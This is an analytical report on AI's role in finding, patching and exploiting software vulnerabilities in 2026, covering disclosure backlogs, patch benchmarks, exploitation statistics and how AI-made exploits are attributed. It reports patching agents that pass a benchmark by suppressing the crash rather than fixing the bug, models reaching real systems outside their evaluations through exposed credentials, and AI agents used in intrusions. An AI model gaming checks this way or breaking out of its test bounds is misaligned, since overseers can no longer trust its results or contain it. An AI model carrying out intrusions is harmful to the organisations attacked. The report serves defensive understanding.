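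Much of the gap between candidates and fixes comes from slow disclosure. Anthropic had reported only about one candidate in seven to maintainers, which it attributes to the human work of checking. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through those firms. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known to maintainers, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has many confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. In June, Garrity estimated that working through the backlog would take 2.4 years. Between May and November, Anthropic gained about 91 candidates a day and reported about 21. At that reporting rate, clearing the November backlog would take more than four years even with no new findings, although many candidates would drop out before being reported.

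Recent reports also lower the fix rate, because maintainers have had little time to act on them. The ledger showed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September. If all 629 patches were for those older reports, maintainers had fixed about 27% of them two months later. Anthropic warned in May that its count would also miss some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

The number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which is mostly evidence that it sorted its findings poorly before reporting them, wasting maintainers' time in another way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats an issue that was already known. Garrity takes the jump as a sign that other people are finding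 the flaws while Anthropic waits. His earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), offers other support for that concern, counting 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Another reason flaws go unfixed is that some findings are weak. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who thinks a flaw is minor may reasonably leave it for later. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate among the 6,376 reviewed findings doesn't rule this out, because it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

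Finally, some maintainers can't keep up. In spring, several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of its reports as of May but only 71% as of November, though some of the later reports had just arrived. Anthropic sent 63% of the reports directly, without having an outside firm check them. Many maintainers had asked for this, but it leaves them to find the false positives.

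Two smaller projects got a larger share of their reported bugs fixed. Trail of Bits, which also supplies fixes, had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases by August 2026. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. KIberblick checks every finding from its own AI search before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it has reported. Neither comparison controls for the age or difficulty of the bugs, but both fit the idea that maintainers fix a larger share of bugs when the searcher does more of the checking or fixing.

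Anthropic has also donated $4 million, which would pay for 16,000 to 40,000 hours of work at $100 to $250 an hour, or roughly three to eight hours for each of the 5,087 reports, if all of it went to the maintainers concerned. Its newer Defender Advantage Fund, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, consists of $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can cover more searching or drafting fixes, but they don't pay maintainers to review the results.

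The pressure on maintainers will probably grow. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In May, Anthropic said such flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covered only the 75 of 530 reported flaws that maintainers had patched by then, so it is weak evidence of how long the others would take.

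### How much of the rise in vulnerabilities is due to AI?

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the total for 2026 at more than 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published CVEs as of November 9, so the two counts probably don't cover the same entries. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

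Public credits for discoveries suggest a much smaller role for AI. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity found 1,061 vulnerabilities that their finders or trackers credited to AI. His analysis implies that about 35,000 CVEs appeared in the first half of 2026, about 11,000 more than in the previous six months. AI would then account for about 3% of the total and at most a tenth of the increase. Anthropic's share of the year's CVEs was about 0.5% by November.

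Those percentages are almost certainly too low. A CVE entry usually credits a person or company and doesn't have to mention the tools they used. At curl, public credits would leave out most of the AI involvement that Stenberg sees in every recent report. Most of the surge also came after Garrity's count. If about 35,000 CVEs appeared by the end of June, another 58,000 followed in just over four months, so the monthly rate more than doubled. Clubic reports that VulnCheck now attributes most of the surge to AI.

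It is still unclear how much changes other than AI contributed to the rise in CVEs. More organisations now issue CVE numbers. Garrity links an earlier rise in exploited flaws to security firms that began assigning numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale, and VulnCheck has also expanded the number it issues. Counting rules also differ, as with the three Firefox entries that covered 316 bugs. A rise in CVEs is therefore a reasonable measure of the extra work for people who install updates, but a poor measure of how many more flaws AI has found.

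### Does AI also make fixing cheaper?

If AI could write reliable fixes, maintainers would need less time for each report. Tests of patching often suggest that it can, but *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why one such result it reports is inflated. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, with a spending limit of $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench, a set of 300 past flaws in C and C++ programs.

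SEC-bench accepts a patch if the original proof of concept no longer crashes the program, so an agent can pass by blocking the crash without fixing the mistake that caused it. Some agents passed this way in CyberGym-E2E. In one case, a compiler prepared data incorrectly, and another part of the program crashed when it read the data. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check where the crash occurred, which left similar operations vulnerable and let the program continue with wrong data. Among 92 tasks where the developers' fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, 64% of the agent's patches still changed one of those functions.

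The other problem is that the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. On average across the agents studied, 25% of patches closely resembled the historical fix.

PatchBench makes both shortcuts harder. Its 213 tasks come from 32 projects, and in each the correct fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, so that an agent can't copy the old fix word for word. They also reviewed every reference fix by hand. A patch then has to pass two sets of checks:

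- **Security:** the program must survive many related inputs that crashed the flawed version, as well as the original one.
- **Normal behaviour:** the program must pass its own tests and give the same results on harmless inputs as a correctly repaired copy.

PatchBench tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's contest. The best three agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the original proof of concept was the only check, 75–82% with the full security checks, and about half when the checks also covered normal behaviour. On average, checking only the proof of concept overstated the share of correct patches by a factor of 1.83. No agent solved 67 of the tasks, and raising the budget as much as fivefold made little difference. PatchBench selects flaws whose cause is hard to locate, so agents should do better on an ordinary mix of flaws.

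If only half of the model's patches are correct, its cost per correct patch doubles, from $5 to $10 if each attempt uses the full SEC-bench limit. Review costs much more. If a maintainer spends half an hour to two hours reviewing each patch at Pesoli and colleagues' hourly rates, the model and the review together cost about $110 to $1,010 per correct patch.

Real flaws may be harder to fix than planted ones. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that submitted 42 patches in the final of DARPA's contest. The organisers accepted 31 of them. Of the 28 patches for flaws that the organisers had planted, 27 were correct, compared with only 4 of the 14 for unintended flaws, which included zero-days. The second group is small, but it is closer to what an open-source maintainer receives.

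Stenberg had a similar experience with the OSS Scanner. Some of its suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Publishing a curl fix can also lead to more work, because researchers now use AI to search each one for anything it missed.

Companies that repair their own software seem to benefit more than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic could count only 97 patched in roughly the first three months of its open-source programme. It attributes the difference mainly to its customers being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

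## What separates a research demonstration from an attack in the wild?

By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which left thousands of known flaws in code that people use. Attackers will probably never exploit most of them. Before AI, attackers had exploited less than 4% of known vulnerabilities, because an attack needs much more than a flaw, or even a working exploit.

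### What an attack needs besides an exploit

Attackers have to be able to reach their targets, so they concentrate on systems that face the internet. Researchers don't have this problem because they run the software on their own machines. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) breaks down the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in the first half of 2026. Nearly a third were in content management systems such as WordPress, and almost 14% were in network edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers that connect an organisation to the internet. Operating systems accounted for less than 9%. Many of the flaws that AI has found in kernels and browser sandboxes help only an attacker who already has some access.

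A real attack also has to get past defences that tests often switch off, and past the people and software monitoring the network. Models are getting better at working through whole networks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models recently solved the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw. The country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Still, a model can fail on a range without the consequences an attacker could face on a real network.

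Reliability matters more in a real attack because a researcher can restart the program after a failure and try again, while a failed attack may crash the victim's server, alert its owner and reveal a valuable zero-day. ExploitBench's check requires three successes in a row, but an exploit that fails one time in five would still pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time would also succeed only about half the time.

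How much stealth an attacker needs depends on their purpose. Spies need to stay hidden, while someone who plans to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom the same day can take more risk of being noticed. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that intruders are going unnoticed for longer because espionage groups and malicious insiders favour quiet, long-term access.

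A flaw's value to an attacker depends on timing. Outsiders could use the 12 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE reported only against machines that had not yet installed the fix. A flaw that an attacker keeps secret can lose its value when somebody else finds it. In Ablon and Bogart's records, this happened to about 5.7% of a stockpile each year, and that rate should rise as searching becomes cheaper for defenders.

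Finally, the attacker needs some way to profit. A simple estimate is

profit = N × p × V − (F + E + N × A)

where N is the number of targets, p the chance of success on each, V the value of a success, F the cost of finding the flaw, E the cost of writing the exploit and A the cost of carrying out one attack. Ablon and Bogart's figures give about $17,000 for F and $12,700 for E. If each of 100 attacks costs another $500, the total is $79,700. If AI then reduces F to $1,000, the total falls to $63,700. Finding the flaw has become 94% cheaper, but the whole operation only 20% cheaper. The $500 is an assumption, and AI can lower A as well, which matters more when there are many targets.

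### Why attackers may not need new flaws

Attackers tend to choose the cheapest reliable way into a system, whether or not it uses a new exploit. A large fall in the cost of finding flaws can therefore have little visible effect for a while.

Suppose a stolen password costs $100 and gets an attacker into a target one time in five, so each break-in costs $500. A new exploit costs $30,000 to find and develop and works on 20 targets, or $1,500 per break-in. Halving the exploit's cost lowers this to $750, and the attacker still buys passwords. The attacker switches only when the exploit costs less than a third of the original amount, which brings each break-in below $500. If a target has no leaked passwords and installs every update, though, the new exploit may be the only way in.

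Intruders rely on passwords less often than this example might suggest. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders first got in through exploits in 32% of cases, voice phishing (tricking someone over the phone) in 11%, earlier break-ins in 10%, stolen credentials in 9% and email phishing in 6%. ComplexDiscovery (2026) cites an IBM figure that exploits accounted for 40% of incidents. Attacks that start from an earlier break-in are organised between groups, with one getting in and handing the access to another. The median time between break-in and handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

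But an exploit doesn't have to use a new flaw. Cisco Talos (2026), the network equipment maker's security research arm, found that 46% of the exploited flaws it was tracking in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. According to the NCSC's annual review, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), even state-linked groups often got in through flaws for which the victim had not installed an available fix.

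AI agents also take easy routes. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models used basic means, such as credentials left exposed. They were presumably capable of more sophisticated attacks but didn't need them.

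Exploitation has grown much more slowly than discovery, which suggests that a shortage of known flaws was not what held attackers back. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, but Garrity counted only 10% more newly exploited flaws. Cisco Talos compared the same months with a year earlier and found 49% more new CVEs and 13% more newly exploited flaws.

Severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose. Cisco Talos looked at about 3,700 flaws with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10. EPSS, a widely used statistical forecast, gave 95% of them a less than 5% chance of being exploited. Of the 32 with a forecast of at least 50%, 25 were already on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

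### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity's VulnCheck study is the most direct attempt to answer this. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with Berkeley researchers' list of AI-assisted discoveries, and checked them against VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. He sees no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to attract attacks.

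Fourteen is a small number, so chance could have moved the rate considerably. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 1,061, p is 14/1,061, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 0.8% to 2.2%. Compared with a rate of 1.4% for other flaws, this makes it unlikely that attackers use AI-credited flaws twice as often, or half as often. The rate could still be 40% lower or 50% higher. There is even less evidence on Anthropic's own discoveries. Garrity found that 126 of them had become published CVEs and that attackers had used one, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 4.4%.

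The interval accounts only for chance, and the two percentages measure slightly different things. The 1.3% is the share of flaws that attackers used in a tracked group of mostly recent ones. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age, divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how old the exploited flaws were.

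| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share of 495 |
|---|---|---|
| Under a day, or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| Over 4 years | 55 | 11% |

A fairer comparison would count only flaws that were both published and exploited in the first half of 2026. At most 347 can qualify, because the other 148 were more than a year old. Nearly all of the 191 that attackers used within a month of publication should qualify. About 35,000 CVEs were published in those six months, so between about 0.5% and 1.0% of them were exploited in the same period.

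The 1.3% figure is a little high compared with that range. Attackers may exploit AI-credited flaws somewhat more often than other new flaws, although the interval includes equal rates. This conclusion would be weaker if the AI list included older flaws, since attackers would have had longer to exploit them.

Many of the AI-credited flaws were very new. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began only in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own programmes in May, according to CyberScoop. In VulnCheck's data, 61% of the evidence of exploitation appeared more than a month after the CVE was published. If the 1,061 flaws had each been public for a month and followed the same pattern, the 14 with evidence of exploitation would eventually become about 36, or 3.4%. This suggests that more attacks will come to light, but not that AI-found flaws are more dangerous, because the same would apply to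 other new flaws.

The lists also miss attacks. VulnCheck runs "canaries", real machines with known flaws, to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the newly exploited flaws against these machines, but only 12 of those were on CISA's list. The comparison would still hold if the lists missed attacks equally often in both groups. However, a careful attack on a few chosen victims is much easier to miss than a mass attack on websites, so the comparison is most informative about mass attacks.

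AI is not always credited for the flaws it finds, so the ordinary group contains an unknown number of AI discoveries. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, and it also hides part of AI's role in the rise in CVEs. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) adds that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws appear in neither group.

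A much larger problem is that the study starts from flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI. Most of those people were defenders, who usually gave the software's maker time to prepare a fix. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret. If investigators later detect the attack, the CVE entry will credit the investigators, and the flaw will appear in VulnCheck's data as an ordinary exploited vulnerability. AI could have found any of the 116 flaws that attackers used by the day of publication, and investigators have linked at least one zero-day exploit to AI.

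The share of exploited flaws in that group fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. This is weak evidence against a surge of zero-days found with AI, because it covers only detected attacks. Garrity also argues that claims about AI's abilities have been overhyped and that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than attackers. His figures support the narrower claim that attackers had not rushed to use the flaws that defenders published. CyberScoop's summary adds that attackers don't exploit AI-found flaws any faster, but this claim has even less support, because the study measured speed only for exploited flaws as a whole.

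### Google's figures for 2026

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion. It examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly CVE disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Exploitation also rose, according to monthly rates calculated from the totals Markovic reports.

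| Exploited flaws recorded by Google | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others, per month | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The monthly rate rose by two thirds, which is far too much to be chance. It rose only for flaws that Google rates as high risk and didn't change for the rest. According to Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, a high-risk flaw directly affects the target's security, works reliably, usually works at scale and leaves the attacker no major obstacle. These are several of the conditions that separate a real attack from a demonstration, so the rating should predict attacks better than a score for severity alone. Part of the increase could still come from better detection, or from Google raising a flaw's rating once attackers start to use it.

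Google attributes most of the growth to n-days, flaws that already have a public fix. It thinks attackers may be using AI to study fixes, announcements and published proofs of concept, and that this may be easier than finding new flaws. Zero-days also rose, from an average of 8 a month to 11. By those figures, they account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month, so n-days make up only a modest majority of the growth. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, adds that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. Without August, the monthly average would be about 9.4, so that month produced more than half of the increase in zero-days.

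Google's evidence that AI caused the increase is indirect. The company says only that attackers may be using AI in this way, and the same increase would occur if attackers had twice as many new flaws to choose from each month.

Google also found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own instructions on a machine. Only 26% of the other flaws did. Google attributes much of the difference in severity to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure and sensitive boundaries. A person who searched only in those places would also find more serious flaws.

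| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium | 3% | 3% |

The last row is 100% minus the two published shares. AI-found flaws were much more likely to be medium risk and much less likely to be low risk, but no more likely to be high risk, the group that accounts for all the growth in exploitation. Markovic's headline, that AI finds the flaws attackers want, is therefore only partly right.

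Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let someone run commands without logging in. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, a group of attackers was using it, and five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed remote-control tools and programs that mine cryptocurrency. The flaw met nearly every condition for an attack, since it was in an internet-facing product, needed no password and offered several ways to make money. Mascellino reports that Google treats such cases as an early indicator and not yet an established trend. In these cases, AI helped a defender find the flaw and attackers used the disclosure, so they don't show attackers finding flaws with AI.

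Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, while VulnCheck put the share at 1.4%, about six times as high. Most of this gap comes from how the two companies collect evidence. VulnCheck added about 82 exploited flaws a month to its list, nearly five times Google's rate. Those flaws were first reported by 79 sources, the largest of which was Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security. Neither percentage is the true rate, and a percentage from one company shouldn't be compared with a count from the other.

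### How quickly do attackers exploit a new flaw?

Published estimates of when exploitation begins range from months after disclosure to days before a fix. Garrity reports a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates a mean of −7 days, or seven days before a fix. CISA's older guidance implies a median of about two days.

| Source | Starting point | Flaws covered | Time to exploitation |
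|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE | 495 added to its KEV list in the first half of 2026 | Median 80 days |
| Mandiant | Release of a fix | Based on investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 | Mean −7 days |
| CISA | Disclosure | Known exploited flaws, with data going back to 2019 | Half within 2 days |

Mandiant's figure is negative because it measures from the release of a fix, and attackers use zero-days before a fix exists. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, explains it as meaning that attackers often exploit flaws a week before the fix. A mean doesn't establish that. Suppose attackers use three flaws 70 days before the fix and seven flaws 20 days after it. The mean is

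(3 × −70 + 7 × 20) / 10 = −7 days

although attackers used most of the flaws after the fix, and none of them a week before it. A median would be 20 days. It depends only on the middle of the range, so a zero-day that stayed secret for a year affects it no more than one that stayed secret for a day.

The choice between a mean and a median can't explain the whole disagreement. Even if every flaw in VulnCheck's table had the shortest time in its row, with zero for the first row, the mean would be about 270 days, because 148 of the flaws were more than a year old. Switching VulnCheck's figure to a mean would therefore move it further from Mandiant's. The main cause must be the selection of flaws. VulnCheck counts the first known attack on any flaw, including one in a forgotten website plugin from four years ago. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, often by spies or extortionists, who are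 more likely to use new flaws.

VulnCheck's date also depends on when somebody noticed an attack. If attackers start using a flaw in March and the earliest evidence dates from May, the attacks appear to have started two months later than they did. Better monitoring could therefore shorten the median even if attackers behaved the same way.

The fall from 120 to 80 days could also come from the sharp rise in the number of CVEs. With more new flaws available to attackers, the typical exploited flaw is newer even if attackers work at the same speed. Garrity's other figures suggest that the fastest attacks have not become more common. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used by publication day fell, and about 200 were in use within a month of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The drop in the median must have come mainly from flaws that attackers began using somewhat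 later.

Defenders can't use any of these figures to decide how long it is safe to wait before installing a particular update. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of the publication of a proof of concept. The median of 80 days includes old plugins, so it doesn't show how quickly an exposed product like this needs an update.

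### The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

VulnCheck's study ended in June and Google's in August. On November 24, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using frameworks, originally built by security professionals for authorised tests, that connect a model to hacking tools. They combined these with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how the agents examine everything a victim has on the internet and quickly try one weakness after another. The results ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems.

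None of the weaknesses was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures at once and cost little to run. The NCSC believes ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

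This is what substitution would predict. In terms of the profit formula, AI had lowered A, the cost of each attack, and attackers were spending the savings on more attempts against familiar weaknesses. The NCSC had forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes in the period to 2027. It also forecast that AI would have its most significant effect in finding flaws and developing exploits, but the November report contains no evidence of that yet.

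Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, a well-known type of mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a database. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

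The type of flaw was decades old, but this instance may have been unknown until the agent found it. If it was in the organisation's own website, it would probably never get a CVE number, because the catalogue mainly covers widely used software. VulnCheck's and Google's counts would then miss it. If Chlipala is right about poorly protected software, we should expect such discoveries, and the counts could miss a great many of them.

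The NCSC's report is useful because the agency hears from victims in many sectors and has no security product to sell. But the report doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't tell whether "marked" means a 20% rise or a tenfold one. The agency's annual review, published three weeks earlier, said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attacks have risen much less than discoveries. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms attribute an overwhelming rise in attacks to AI, though others disagree.

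These agents try every weakness in turn, which leaves many entries in a victim's logs. This makes their attacks easier to detect, and probably easier to count, than those of a patient human intruder. The NCSC warns that this may change if developers design future frameworks for stealth.

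## How can defenders tell that an exploit was made with AI, and what should they conclude?

Any count of AI-assisted attacks depends on someone recognising that the attacker used AI. Agents like those the NCSC described are fairly easy to recognise from a victim's logs. A single exploit is harder to judge, because it can work equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, and it contains no record of how anyone found the flaw.

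AI attribution is the judgement that someone used AI to find a vulnerability, write an exploit or run an attack. It is separate from identifying the attacker. Investigators may know which group has an exploit without knowing how the group made it, or they may recognise AI-written code without knowing who produced it.

### Four claims in one label

People who call something an "AI-made exploit" may mean any of these:

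- **AI found the flaw.** A model noticed the mistake in the software.
- **AI wrote the code.** A model turned knowledge of the flaw into a working script.
- **AI ran the attack.** An agent chose and carried out steps against a real target, with little or no human direction.
- **AI helped.** Someone used a model for a smaller task, such as researching a target or explaining an error message.

AI may have found the flaw, written the exploit or carried out the attack, and each can be true without the others. A person can find a flaw by reading code and then ask a chatbot to write the exploit script. An AI agent can attack a company with a ten-year-old exploit that a person wrote.

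*Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, by the security company Deepwatch, describes a campaign in which AI gathered information about the targets but could not get past login barriers when it tried to exploit them. The attacker then used that information to break into network appliances and servers by hand, and stole data. "AI-orchestrated" accurately describes the reconnaissance but not the break-ins.

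The claim that AI helped make an exploit is the easiest to support and the least useful. Google's researchers already assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity, according to ITPro. If they are right, defenders learn almost nothing from evidence that a particular attacker used it.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

Investigators rely on four kinds of evidence, any of which can support the claim that AI helped. The ratings in the table are rough.

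| Evidence | AI found the flaw | AI wrote the code | AI ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider's logs | Strong, if they cover the search | Strong | Strong, if they match the victim's records |
| Tools recovered from the attacker | Strong, if they include records of the search | Strong, if they include drafts | Strong, if they match the victim's records |
| Style of the code | Very weak | Moderate | None |
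| Speed or volume | Very weak | Weak | Weak to moderate |

A company that runs a model can see what its users ask for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proofs of concept. This is strong evidence that the group used AI to work on exploits, but not that it used any of those exploits on a victim. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* reports that the operators of another campaign, GTG-1002, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against more than 30 organisations, and that the agent mapped their systems and exploited flaws with custom code. Because the agent ran on Anthropic's models, Anthropic was in a position to see the attack itself.

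A provider's logs cover only its own models, however, so they don't record an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Google also reports that attackers use relay services that pool many accounts, which makes it harder to tell who sent which request. And since outsiders can't inspect the logs, they have to trust the provider's description of them.

Defenders can examine tools recovered from an attacker without relying on an AI provider. Google found an exposed server running an agent platform for reconnaissance, with instruction files and stored memory for the agents. CyberInsider reports that the platform later appeared as a dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud services. Files like these are good evidence of what the operator built the agents to do, but defenders need run records that match what happened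 on victims' machines to establish what the agents did.

Speed is much weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that a second campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations, and that its operators are believed to have built their exploits with language models. That may well be right, since the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. But even before AI, attackers often exploited flaws within four days of disclosure.

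### Google's zero-day case of May 2026

The public evidence for the best-known AI attribution so far is mostly the style of the code. In May 2026, Google reported finding criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login check after the password) in a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid user's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*.

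Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use the exploit together against many targets at once. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Help Net Security that criminals often use zero-days in rapid campaigns like this one because extortion makes it hard to keep using one for long. Google alerted the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. It cites three features of the script:

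- **Tutorial-like comments.** The code contained many explanatory notes of the kind that a teacher might write for students.
- **An invented severity score.** The script gave the flaw a score on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10, but no such score existed.
- **Textbook formatting.** The script was unusually tidy, with detailed help menus and neatly defined colours for its output.

All three are signs of who wrote the code. The invented score is probably the strongest sign, because models often make up plausible details and a criminal has little reason to rate a secret flaw. The comments and help menus are weaker signs, because several groups were going to share this exploit and people often document tools they write for others.

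None of the three features indicates who found the flaw. Google makes a separate argument about that, based on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Fuzzers would miss such a mistake, while a language model can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended. AI could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, but so could a person reading the code carefully. The argument is persuasive only if criminals find most flaws of this type with AI, and nobody has published figures on that.

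Hultquist was more cautious about the discovery than Google's report. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google was fairly confident that the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, but had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the vulnerability. Both statements can be true only if the report's phrase "support the discovery" can mean something less than finding the flaw, such as explaining parts of the code to a person looking for one.

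No attack using the exploit is known, so there is no evidence that AI ran one. Google writes that its own discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. The public evidence supports the claims that AI helped and that it wrote at least part of the code, but does not establish whether AI found the flaw.

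Google may have evidence it hasn't published. It withheld details of how it obtained the exploit, and told CyberScoop it was confident that the model used was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos. Tidy formatting could hardly rule out two particular models, so Google presumably had other evidence, such as Gemini's logs. That is a reason to take Google's judgement seriously, although readers can't check the evidence.

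Some retellings dropped the caution in Google's wording. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* describes what may be the first known case of criminals using AI "to discover and weaponize" a zero-day. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls it an "AI-enabled attack" that was "detected and stopped", in a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated. A count of AI attacks based on such a database would include this one, even though the attack never began as far as anyone knows.

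### How much do the signs in the code prove?

The same signs can be good evidence that a model wrote a script and poor evidence that AI found the flaw. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI finds 10% of the flaws that attackers exploit. Models write the scripts for 90% of the flaws AI finds and 45% of the others. The telltale signs appear in 60% of the scripts that models write and 5% of those that people write.

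Out of 20,000 exploits, the numbers would be:

| Who found the flaw, and who wrote the script | Scripts | Scripts with the signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it, a model wrote the script | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| AI found it, a person wrote the script | 200 | 10 |
| A person found it, a model wrote the script | 8,100 | 4,860 |
| A person found it, a person wrote the script | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,445 |

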